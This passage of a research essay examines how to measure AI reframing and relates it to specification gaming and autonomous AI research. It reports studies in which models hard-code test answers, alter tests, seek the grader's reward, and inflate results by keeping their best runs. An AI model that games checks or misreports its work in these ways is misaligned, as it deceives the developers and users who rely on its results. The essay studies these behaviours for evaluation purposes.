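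The remaining gap in mathematics means that an evaluator can't count the word "wait" as evidence of reframing. It doesn't prove that shifting does damage, because a model may change course mainly when an attempt has started badly. The method also misses any change that a model doesn't put into words, including one it makes before it starts writing.

The model did better when told to reconsider than when left to do so on its own. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent when the researchers added an instruction to think again, though some of that gain may have come from correcting arithmetic errors.

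### Supplying a better representation

Changing the representation for the solver tests more directly whether representation is the obstacle. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in November with 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming. A language model without access to the answers rewrote each problem in three ways: by splitting it into subgoals, by recasting it as a different type of task, and by stripping it down to its structure. Every rewrite had to keep the meaning, the constraints and the set of correct answers.

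Eight models averaged 56.0 percent on the original wording. If the researchers counted a problem as solved whenever the original or any rewrite led to a correct answer, the average was 83.6 percent. Some of this gain of 27.6 points comes from having several tries, so they ran controls on GPT-4o-mini:

| What GPT-4o-mini received | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original wording, one attempt | 43.7% |
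| Original wording, six attempts | 54.8% |
| Original and five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| Original and a fixed set of structured rewrites | 76.0% |

In many failures, therefore, the model could not work with the problem as stated but had the skills to solve a better statement of it. But rewriting could also lower accuracy. Recasting the task, for example, lowered it by 24.6 points on problems that mainly involved searching. The researchers drew up a rule for matching rewrites to types of problem and tried it on another 1,064 problems. Under the rule, about a fifth of them were rewritten, and accuracy on those rose by 11.0 points. When a model chose rewrites without the rule, accuracy on the problems it changed fell by 5.6 points. Producing a helpful restatement seems to be easier for these models than choosing the right one.

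*CREATE* (2026) made a similar comparison in October using picture puzzles. The models had to recognise a word in each photograph and find another word that linked them all. When given the cue words as text, the models solved 53 percent of the puzzles, and the best model solved 90 percent. Supplying the words raised scores significantly, so much of the difficulty was in recognising them from the photographs.

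In research, a vaguer prompt may be enough to make an AI change its representation of a problem. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes AI agents working on research problems in mathematics. One agent spent eight hours on a single approach. After a prompt made it reconsider what kind of problem it had, it found an elementary proof within fifteen minutes. Without a control run, we can't tell what would have happened without the prompt. The other successes in the paper also came from changing the approach, such as replacing reflections with rotations.

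Reframing is harder to measure when a problem has no correct answer. If office workers complain that a lift is slow, for example, a designer might treat the problem as boredom and improve the waiting area. Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, had 280 designers reframe problems of this sort, 62 of them alone and the rest with GPT-4o. Fifteen designers who understood reframing well then rated the results. Reframings made with GPT-4o did not differ significantly in novelty or usefulness from those made alone, whether the model supplied finished reframings, guided the designer through nine steps or simply chatted. The study was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones. It also measured what designers did with the model, and they may have rejected good suggestions.

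### Problems that defeat the familiar method

Some benchmarks turn Boden's categories into test sets. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained models on problems that one method solves, then gave them similar problems on which it fails or takes far too long. One training set consists of equations that a solver can crack by testing simple fractions. The matching test includes

$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0$$

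which has no such solution. If the solver substitutes $x = t - 2/t$, most of the terms cancel and leave

$$t^5 - \frac{32}{t^5} = 4$$

This is a quadratic equation in $t^5$, with solutions 8 and −4. Both lead to $x = 2^{3/5} - 2^{2/5}$, or about 0.196. The substitution is a real change of representation, but a solver with a calculator could reach 0.196 by repeated approximation. The test's designers therefore have to require an exact answer or ban calculators.

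Reinforcement learning on a thousand problems raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores on familiar problems, but its scores on most of the transformative sets stayed near zero. Only one set showed a noticeable gain, of 10 points, and there the model was still using the old method on variants easy enough to solve that way. On another set, training lowered accuracy from 70 to about 40 percent, much as practice hurt Luchins's subjects. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) applied the same categories to programming and also found the transformative problems hardest.

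These results concern small models and one way of training them. Sun and colleagues also tested larger models of the time, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, but on problems of increasing complexity, not on the transformative sets. An evaluator can reuse the design but shouldn't take the near-zero scores as a guide to systems at the end of 2026.

### Extending data into a new dimension

A test can also call for a new representation when the old one fits perfectly. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, considers someone who has measured a quantity at points $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and must predict it at a new point $x$. The test is whether there are weights $\alpha_i$ such that

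$$x = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

The prediction is interpolation if weights between 0 and 1 work, and extrapolation if it needs weights outside that range. If no weights work, Ord calls it hyperpolation, because the new point lies in a direction in which the data never varied. For example, with measurements at (1, 0) and (3, 0), predicting the value at (2, 0) is interpolation, at (5, 0) extrapolation, and at (2, 1) hyperpolation.

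This sounds impossible, but the shape of the data can give a clue. In Ord's main example, all the measurements lie on the line $y = -20$ and fit the curve

$$f(x) = \cos\sqrt{x^2 + 400}$$

The 400 looks arbitrary until someone notices that it is $(-20)^2$. Replacing it with $y^2$ gives $\cos\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$, which describes circular ripples around a dropped stone. At the centre, (0, 0), this formula gives 1, whereas someone who assumed that $y$ made no difference would predict $\cos 20$, or about 0.41.

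Ord notes that Lucas and colleagues introduced the same idea in 2012, under the name superspace extrapolation. Their experiment showed that people can do it, and that their responses fit a preference for mathematically simple functions.

An evaluator could generate such problems in large numbers and score them automatically. But infinitely many surfaces pass through any curve, so the "right" answer is only the simplest one, and a program might find it by trying short formulas in order of length. Asking for a value at a new $y$ also reveals that $y$ matters. In a stricter version, the evaluator would show only the curve and ask the solver to explain it.

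Ord suspected in 2024 that weak hyperpolation was holding AI back, and cited the apparent lack of new results in mathematics or science from general-purpose models. That evidence is out of date, as the proofs in *A First Proof Sprint* illustrate, although a new proof need not involve a new dimension. He also described models that turn a photograph into a video, which adds a time dimension. These models learned to do this from many example videos, so they may be interpolating, even though going from a single photograph to a video is hyperpolation.

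### The designer's imagination as a limit

Inventing these problems is itself a creative task. The designer must know a representation that most solvers will miss, so the test covers only changes of representation that people have already thought of. It leaves out those that nobody has thought of, which worry safety evaluators most.

Problem designers also overlook valid solutions. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer to each riddle, but found that some real riddles had sensible literal answers and some altered ones had valid inventive answers, so they changed their scoring. Generating problems from templates, as OMEGA does, saves labour but repeats a small number of tricks, and a developer could train a model to use them.

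The objection is weaker when answers are easy to check. A designer can set a problem that existing methods can't solve within a fixed budget and accept any correct solution. Someone still has to work out whether the solution used a new representation or only a cleverer search, but the designer doesn't have to think of the representation in advance.

### A test with traps, controls and hints

A sound test starts with two matched versions of a problem. The obvious representation works for the control version but not for the trap version. The two should look alike and require the same background knowledge. The evaluator then presents the trap version again in a separate session, with a hint that supplies the new representation but not the answer. On a matchstick problem, the hint might be that the solver may change the operators.

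The pattern of scores is more informative than any one of them:

| Control | Trap | Trap with hint | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The system finds the representation or already knows it |
| High | Low | High | It can use the representation but does not find it |
| High | Low | Low | It cannot use the representation, so the test says nothing about finding it |
| Low | High | High | It applies the trick whether or not the problem calls for it |

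Suppose a system solves 30 of 40 trap problems with the hint, and 12 of those 30 without it. Its rate of finding a representation it can use is 12/30, or 0.4. The raw score of 12/40, or 0.3, is lower because it includes the ten problems the system couldn't solve even with the hint.

The hint needs a control, because any extra sentence might help by warning the system that the problem is unusual. The evaluator can run one control with an irrelevant hint of the same length, and another that tells the system only that the obvious method fails. An instruction to list and change assumptions, as in Universe of Thoughts, is also a hint, so it doesn't belong in the main condition. *The next Fourier transform* makes a related point about mathematics benchmarks. If the question names the decisive object, a system can succeed without noticing any problem with the original representation.

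The problems should be new and private. Mizumoto and colleagues plan to keep 159 of their riddles secret and to write others after a model's training has ended. Each problem also needs its own session, because solving one can reveal how to solve the next. In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (2026), people solved five matchstick problems while thinking aloud. After their first success, the way they talked about the problems kept changing only if the later problems were of the same type.

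The evaluator again needs to run several attempts per problem, because a rare success may matter. The evaluator should report both the average success rate and whether any attempt succeeded, since the average is closer to what the system will do in ordinary use. The answers must also be hard to guess, or some of the repeated attempts will succeed by luck.

### When the system already knows the trick

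A high score in all three conditions doesn't show whether the system worked out the new representation or recalled it from training. New wording doesn't settle this, because a reworded riddle can rely on a pun that was in the training data. The altered riddles expose a system that uses a trick indiscriminately, but a system that learned in training both the trick and when to use it will pass.

*The next Fourier transform* proposes giving a system only the mathematics available before a historical change of representation, withholding later terms and constructions, and not mentioning that a change is needed. For a language model, that means restricting the training data, as the developers of talkie did. The paper also recommends reporting separately whether the resulting representation is a rediscovery, a transfer from another field or a genuine invention.

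Without that control, an evaluator can compare success on problems whose tricks are common in print with success on problems whose tricks are rare. If success falls steeply as the tricks become rarer, while scores with the hint stay level, the system is probably relying on recall. If success doesn't fall, reframing becomes more plausible, though a large model's training data may include the rare tricks too.

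## Checking the measures against specification gaming

A system that can change how it represents a puzzle won't necessarily use that ability to exploit a badly written objective. If a reframing score is to be a warning sign of specification gaming, systems with high scores should game their objectives more often, or in stranger ways, than equally capable systems with low scores. That requires at least some gaming to depend on reframing, and much of it doesn't.

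### Where gaming and reframing overlap

To apply Wiggins's framework to specification gaming, let $R$ be the rules the designer had in mind, written or not, and let $E$ be the score the system receives. Some gamed outputs break $R$ but do well under $E$, so they fit what Wiggins called productive aberration. This is an inference, because he was writing about creative programs, not faulty objectives. Other gamed outputs break no rule about what kind of thing to produce. For example, a program that passes its visible tests but fails on other inputs is a bad program, but it is still the kind of program the designer intended.

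Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. Wiggins's remedy for productive aberration is to widen $R$ to include the valuable outputs. Here the designers would instead have to keep $R$ and correct $E$, for example by also requiring the top face to be above the bottom one.

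Like the boat in CoastRunners, the arm did not reframe anything, since it had never assumed that blocks should stay upright. Whether a system reframes and whether its designer wants the result are separate matters, which gives four cases:

| | The designer wants the result | The designer does not want the result |
|---|---|---|
| No reframing | A model repairs a program by a standard method | A model writes the expected test answers into the program |
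| Reframing | A solver settles the domino puzzle by counting colours | A system drops an assumption it held about the task and scores well in a way nobody intended |

A benchmark's gaming rate covers the whole right-hand column, while a reframing score concerns the bottom row, so they share one cell. If that cell is nearly empty, even a perfect reframing score will predict little about the gaming rate.

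The rule for counting reframings also has to change before it can apply to specification gaming. It credits an answer only if the answer meets every requirement, but a gamed answer always fails something the designer wanted. The evaluator would have to take the requirements only from the written objective and treat the designer's unwritten expectations as assumptions that a solver may drop.

### Surprising exploits without reframing

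The best-known early case of specification gaming comes from Lenat's Eurisko, in which some rules took credit for other rules' discoveries. The program gave each rule a number for its worth and raised that number when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. Lenat reported that one of the first rules the program wrote soon had almost the highest possible worth, although he and his colleagues could not see why. They found that whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. They eventually moved a small part of the code to where the rules could not modify it.

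Eurisko did not need to understand credit to produce this ingenious-looking trick. It varied its rules and kept the ones with high worth, so a rule that received undeserved credit was bound to survive once it appeared.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms. The researchers had mostly shared these accounts with one another, because the stories rarely suited a scientific paper. Some concern programs that subverted their makers' intentions, and others concern bugs that nobody had noticed until evolution exploited them. In one, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to walk with as little foot contact as possible. They thought a gait with no foot contact was impossible, until evolution found one in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows. To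 find this gait, a person would have had to drop the assumption that walking needs feet, which was not built into the evolutionary program.

The catalogue that Krakovna and colleagues drew on had about 60 examples in 2020, combining older lists with new contributions. In one example, a simulated robot that was meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid instead. Both collections are useful records of what can go wrong, but people contributed these cases because they were surprising. So the collections don't show how often gaming happens, and they probably make it look more inventive than it usually is.

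Some gaming comes from too little exploration. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao turned small grid games into text and gave them to language models. On a circular race track, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward, and continued after writing in its reasoning that it was doing so. The researchers then trained smaller models directly on the reward in several of the games. These models settled into locally rewarding behavior before discovering the safer strategy, and the gap between the visible reward and the hidden safety score widened.

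The race track is a weaker example of specification gaming than it looks. GPT-5-mini, which went back and forth, averaged a visible reward of 9.4, while a Qwen model that drove proper laps averaged 24.1. Going back and forth earned less of the reward it was supposed to exploit, so it seems more like poor play than gaming. The prompts also left out the goal of the game. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

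Programming exploits are mostly routine too. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) sorts coding agents' exploits into three types: hard-coding the answers to known tests, changing the tests, and submitting a rough method that works for many cases but not all. Three commercial agents hard-coded answers in 0 to 2.1 percent of runs on 145 clearly stated problems, and in 22 to 44 percent of runs on nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. Some of those nine were practically impossible to pass honestly, so the rates depended heavily on the tests.

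### A broad test of propensity

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings. They counted an action as gaming if it scored highly but developers or users did not intend it.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Giving angry customers the link for rating the service less often than friendly ones |
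| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding a message that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Programming (easy and hard versions) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
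| Multiple choice, action rewarded | Picking a misaligned action that the prompt links to high reward |

For customer service and email, they subtracted the model's behaviour in a comparison case, so a model that always forgot the rating link would not count as gaming. Every frontier model they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and the two Claude models had the lowest.

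To measure the effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning, they compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after such training. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. The smallest rise was in the OLMo pair, whose starting model had already been trained on written reasoning from two other reasoning models. In the other three pairs, the rate rose by at least 56 percent. Averaged across models, it rose by 301 percent in the programming and data-entry settings and by 43 percent in the rest, possibly because developers train heavily on mathematics and code.

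Part of the rise may be due to greater competence, because the models without reasoning training had more trouble making progress in the complicated settings and sometimes never reached the point where they could game anything.

Letting a model reason for longer had only a weak effect on gaming. All six models compared gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level.

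Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately chose exploits that are easy to work out, so one would expect a weak effect. If an exploit requires skill, a weak model that would use it if able scores the same as a strong model that is able to use it but doesn't. Easy exploits avoid this problem, so they measure propensity more fairly across models of different ability. The researchers accept that they may miss more complex gaming as a result.

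This choice also means the rates barely measure invention. The researchers thought of each exploit and built it into the setting, so the model only had to decide whether to take it. In one multiple-choice setting, the prompt even names the answer that will score well. If a customer-service model found some other way to raise its ratings, the formula would not count it. If a programming model passed the faulty test by a method nobody had seen before, that would count the same as the most obvious trick. A correlation between these rates and a reframing score would therefore show that reframers are more willing to game, but not that they find new ways to do it.

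### What larger tasks add

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. Every job had both an honest solution and shortcuts. The benchmark used fixed rules to search the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, including taking answers from files next to the task, changing what the test measured, and skipping required steps.

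Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for two Claude 4.5 models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but learned mainly from examples instead of reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6 percent. When the tasks were made harder to complete honestly but the same shortcuts were available, every model's rate rose, with OpenAI's o3 going from 11.8 to 19.6 percent.

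Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, looked at the finished product instead. Agents wrote 30 large programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel, and could see one set of tests while they worked. A hidden set combined the same features in realistic ways. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

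Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap remained. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but when they read the programs they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones for this reason. The most striking exploit was a "compiler" that stored the right outputs for the visible tests and compiled nothing. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of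 the hidden ones, but the search program that managed the agent kept whichever version had the higher visible score. Storing answers in a table is also an old technique, regardless of the table's size.

The two benchmarks differ on how gaming relates to general ability. In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps. In Thaman's results, exploit rate and success rate correlate at only about 0.26, and the two most successful models, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3, had exploit rates of 0 and 11.8 percent. A reframing score that mostly reflected general ability would correlate negatively with SpecBench's gap, which would make reframing look like a protection against gaming. An evaluator therefore has to calculate specificity over capability separately for each benchmark.

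### Why training can favour reward-seeking

These studies measure what models do, but a model can use the same exploit out of habit or because it has worked out what will score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much models' behaviour depends on what they believe the grader, the automated process that scores them, will reward. They call this reward-seeking in their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

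They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards a feature $f$ and that some other authority, such as the user, prefers its opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The grader gap is the difference in how often the copies then show $f$:

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

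A model that ignored the grader and followed the other authority would have a negative gap. The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, a model could finish its task only by breaking a promise. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 percent of the time in the first case and 24 percent in the second.

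*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) points out that a model may game from a narrow habit without thinking about reward, while a reward-seeker may behave well. This month vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not replicate the effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had found that gaming rose by 32 percent in their Olmo 3 pair. If both results hold for the same versions of the model, training can increase gaming without noticeably increasing reward-seeking.

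A simple equation from evolutionary biology helps to explain how such traits spread. Let $z$ be 1 if a response shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w$ be the factor by which training multiplies that response's probability. The change in the share of responses with the trait is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Suppose half of a model's responses show the trait, and training multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8. The average of the multiplier $w$ is 1 and its covariance with the trait is 0.1, so the share of responses with the trait rises from 50 to 60 percent. A trait can spread this way without causing the reward. In a toy experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) based the reward only on the quality of an action, and a trait that was correlated with quality still spread.

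Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduced a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that variety in the training tasks is one such pressure towards reward-seeking. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. A likely reason is that a habit that earns reward in one kind of task is useless in the others, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them.

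In the experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a trait could not spread if no response showed it. By the same logic, training can't make an exploit common until the model has produced it, so the place to look for invention is the exploit's first appearance. A high gaming rate measured later may only reflect how well training spread an exploit the model stumbled on long before.

### Counting exploits that nobody has listed

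An evaluator who wants to measure invention could compare each exploit with a catalogue of known ones, which then serves as the reference pool. None of the benchmarks above reports such a figure. Suppose two models each complete 1,000 runs on the same tasks:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed runs | 200 | 40 |
| Gamed runs whose exploit is not in the catalogue | 10 | 20 |
| Gaming rate | 20% | 4% |
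| Share of gaming that is new | 5% | 50% |
| New gaming as a share of all runs | 1% | 2% |

By the usual measure, model A is five times worse, so a developer who mainly wants reliable software should prefer model B. But an overseer who has guarded against every known exploit has more to fear from B, because half of its gaming would be unfamiliar.

The share of gaming that is new can mislead if the evaluator reports it alone. If A's developers trained it to stop 180 of its 190 familiar exploits, that share would rise from 5 to 50 percent even though A had become no more inventive. New gaming as a share of all runs would stay at 1 percent, so the evaluator should report both. The counts are also small enough for chance to matter. Even if every run were independent, two equally inventive models would differ by as much as 10 against 20 between 5 and 10 percent of the time. Someone also has to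 group the exploits by the idea behind them, because B may have found one new trick and repeated it in all 20 runs, while A found ten.

The catalogue's worst omission is the exploits nobody has noticed. Suppose reviewers catch 95 percent of familiar exploits but only 40 percent of new ones. B's 20 detected new cases would then imply about 50 actual ones, and a model whose exploits were strange enough could score zero. Thaman acknowledges that fixed rules may miss new strategies. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but a sample of that size can't rule out exploits in as many as 6 percent of unflagged runs, which is close to the average rate of 6.5 percent that the rules detected.

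The count also depends on how finely the catalogue divides exploits. Almost anything a model does to a test will fit a category as broad as "changing what the test measures", so a catalogue of six such categories would rarely record anything new. Zhao and colleagues mention a collection of 3,632 recorded exploits. Against a list of individual cases, any flaw in newly written software counts as new, even if the model found it by trying the usual things. The evaluator should fix the level of detail before the runs, and also the catalogue's date, because a growing catalogue would make an unchanged model look less inventive every year. Some exploits will be missing from the catalogue only because a company never published them.

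To count an uncatalogued exploit as a reframing, the evaluator still has to show that the system held an assumption and set it aside. The system's written reasoning may help. In Thaman's runs, 72 percent of exploits by models that showed their reasoning came with an explicit rationale, usually that the shortcut was more efficient. If a model mentions the intended method and then rejects it, that is some evidence that it understood the task as its designer did. But the other 28 percent of exploits had no explicit rationale, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its action.

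Closing the known shortcuts first would make new ones easier to see. When Thaman did this, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent with almost no loss of successful work. Thaman identified the remaining exploits using the same six categories, so nobody knows how many were new or what the rules missed. To find out, people would have to read a sample of both the flagged and unflagged runs.

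An evaluator could then give the same models the matched trap and control problems and test whether their reframing scores predict new gaming after accounting for general ability. Thirteen models would be too few for a convincing answer, because only a correlation above about 0.55 would be statistically significant. Adding several versions of one model would help less than adding the same number of unrelated models, because the versions would share most of their training.

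## Checking the measures against autonomous research

Reframing a problem is often welcome in research, unlike in specification gaming. If a reframing score measures something useful, models with high scores should get further in research without human direction than equally capable models with low scores. None of the studies below tested its models for reframing, so the comparison has to be indirect.

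### Withholding a known discovery

A model can't recall a discovery that people made after its training data ends. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test that relies on this, InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI. It asks a model to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper the model has never seen. The first withheld method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. If $s$ is the score of the model's method, $s_0$ that of the existing method and $s^*$ that of SDPO, then

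$$\text{share of the gain} = \frac{s - s_0}{s^* - s_0}$$

Sol reached 15 percent, while Fable 5's method brought no improvement. A generous assessment would give Sol 35 percent, but its method made training much slower, so Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

The design avoids several problems with other tests. The evaluator knows that a better method exists and doesn't need to list assumptions in advance or ask a judge what is novel. An experiment decides whether the model's method is as good. A model can earn full marks for an idea that no researcher has had, which IdeaTaste would have marked down. But the score measures value, not novelty, so a model could match SDPO by tuning old methods skilfully, or score poorly because it had a new idea and failed to make it work. *InnoGym*, a benchmark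 of 18 engineering and science tasks, therefore scores improvement over the best known solution separately from difference in method. Some agents tested on it found novel approaches that were not robust enough to improve performance much.

Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, but it still could not match the paper's result, much like a model that fails a trap problem even with the hint. Fable 5 may therefore have failed to improve on the existing method as much because of poor execution as because of a lack of ideas.

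The test goes out of date quickly. The SDPO paper came out in January 2026, and newer models had probably trained on it by the time Epoch published its results in October. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never named the method in its account, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments.

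The old models remain usable because their training data stays the same. An evaluator can run them on each newly withheld discovery to see how hard that discovery is. If Sol reaches 30 percent on a second discovery and a newer model reaches 40 percent, the newer model's progress is the difference between 30 and 40, not between 15 and 40.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores, although they acknowledged in their transcripts that this was misleading. If the scores vary at random around the same average, the best of ten runs will typically beat that average by about 1.5 standard deviations. Selecting scores this way is specification gaming, but it is an old trick and involves no reframing.

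### Research questions without a fixed metric

InnovationEval works because a training method can be scored. Many research questions have no such score, so developers often submit AI-written papers to conferences instead. Acceptance is weak evidence, since a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

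In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced "shadow evaluations". They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to the web. The people who had spent months on each question then reviewed the agent's paper.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality and 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. An originality rating would therefore have been a poor guide to whether the agents had answered the question.

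The agents were weaker at pursuing ideas than at proposing them. They proposed directions much like those the original researchers had taken, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Within ten hours both agents had given up their most ambitious targets, and neither made a fundamental change of approach after that. They asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times and never got an acceptance, but they added caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the study. Each finished with time left and more than half its budget unspent.

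This looks like the impasse that should prompt a change of representation, but the agents didn't make one. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the study's researchers disagreed about why. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents had locked themselves into early conclusions and couldn't use feedback. An evaluator could test these explanations by giving a fresh agent the failed experiments but none of the first agent's conclusions. If the fresh agent finds a better approach, lock-in is the more likely cause.

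Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. A repeat on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

### The mathematics of late 2026

On 20 November, six weeks after Epoch's disappointing results, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that a full check finished the next day without errors.

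Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length, describes the argument as a descendant of one by Stepanov. Stepanov worked in a setting where an analogous hypothesis was already a theorem. To bound the number $N$ of points on a curve, he built a function that is zero at every point, and zero $m$ times over at each. A function of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats, so

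$$mN \le D$$

and a larger $m$ gives a tighter bound. Repeated zeros show up in a function's derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives in the ordinary sense, so the method had no obvious equivalent for primes. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes and their powers up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$.

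It is unclear whether this proof is a reframing. Alpöge describes "combining two quite different ideas", which Boden would call combinational creativity. But the proof also seems to drop the assumption that Stepanov's method needs something like a derivative. Under the counting rule, the proof would count if that assumption had been listed beforehand and the argument failed without dropping it. Nobody had published such a list, and it is easy to write one once the answer is known.

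Mathematicians can't yet tell how novel the proof is by reading it. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove, and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses. That list shows how much of the proof is old, but not whether the combination is new. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of Move 37, although Go players could see that move on the board.

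The exponent of matrix multiplication is easier to measure, though no easier to interpret. Multiplying two large $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^{\omega}$ operations, and researchers had spent decades lowering the best known upper bound on $\omega$. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reviewed this record in August and found "no sign of acceleration". Six improvements since 2010 had lowered the bound by only 0.0024, to 2.371339. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large as those six improvements combined. In November the company added a proof that no method can do better, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

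Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2. Someone who expects 2 has little reason to look for a proof that 9/4 is the limit, just as someone who thinks dominoes can cover the board keeps trying to place them. But a system with no view on the answer could try to prove several possible limits without dropping any assumption. The size of the improvement doesn't show whether a system dropped the assumption or never made it.

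A third result settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal Anthropic model found an operator for which no such subspace exists. The paper is five pages long, so mathematicians should be able to judge its method much sooner than that of the Riemann proof. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read published counterexamples for other kinds of space, and readers will need to establish whether the new one extends their constructions or starts from a different idea.

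### Whether agents can transform a conceptual space

*On the Creativity of AI Agents*, by Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi, argued in April 2026 that such systems do not reach transformational creativity. Agents are no longer limited to predetermined tools because they can write their own, but the model that writes them is still a probabilistic model of human language. Franceschelli and Musolesi therefore expect new tools to fill gaps in a conceptual space rather than change it. They accept that models can prove new theorems from established premises, but say that models cannot formulate original premises from experience.

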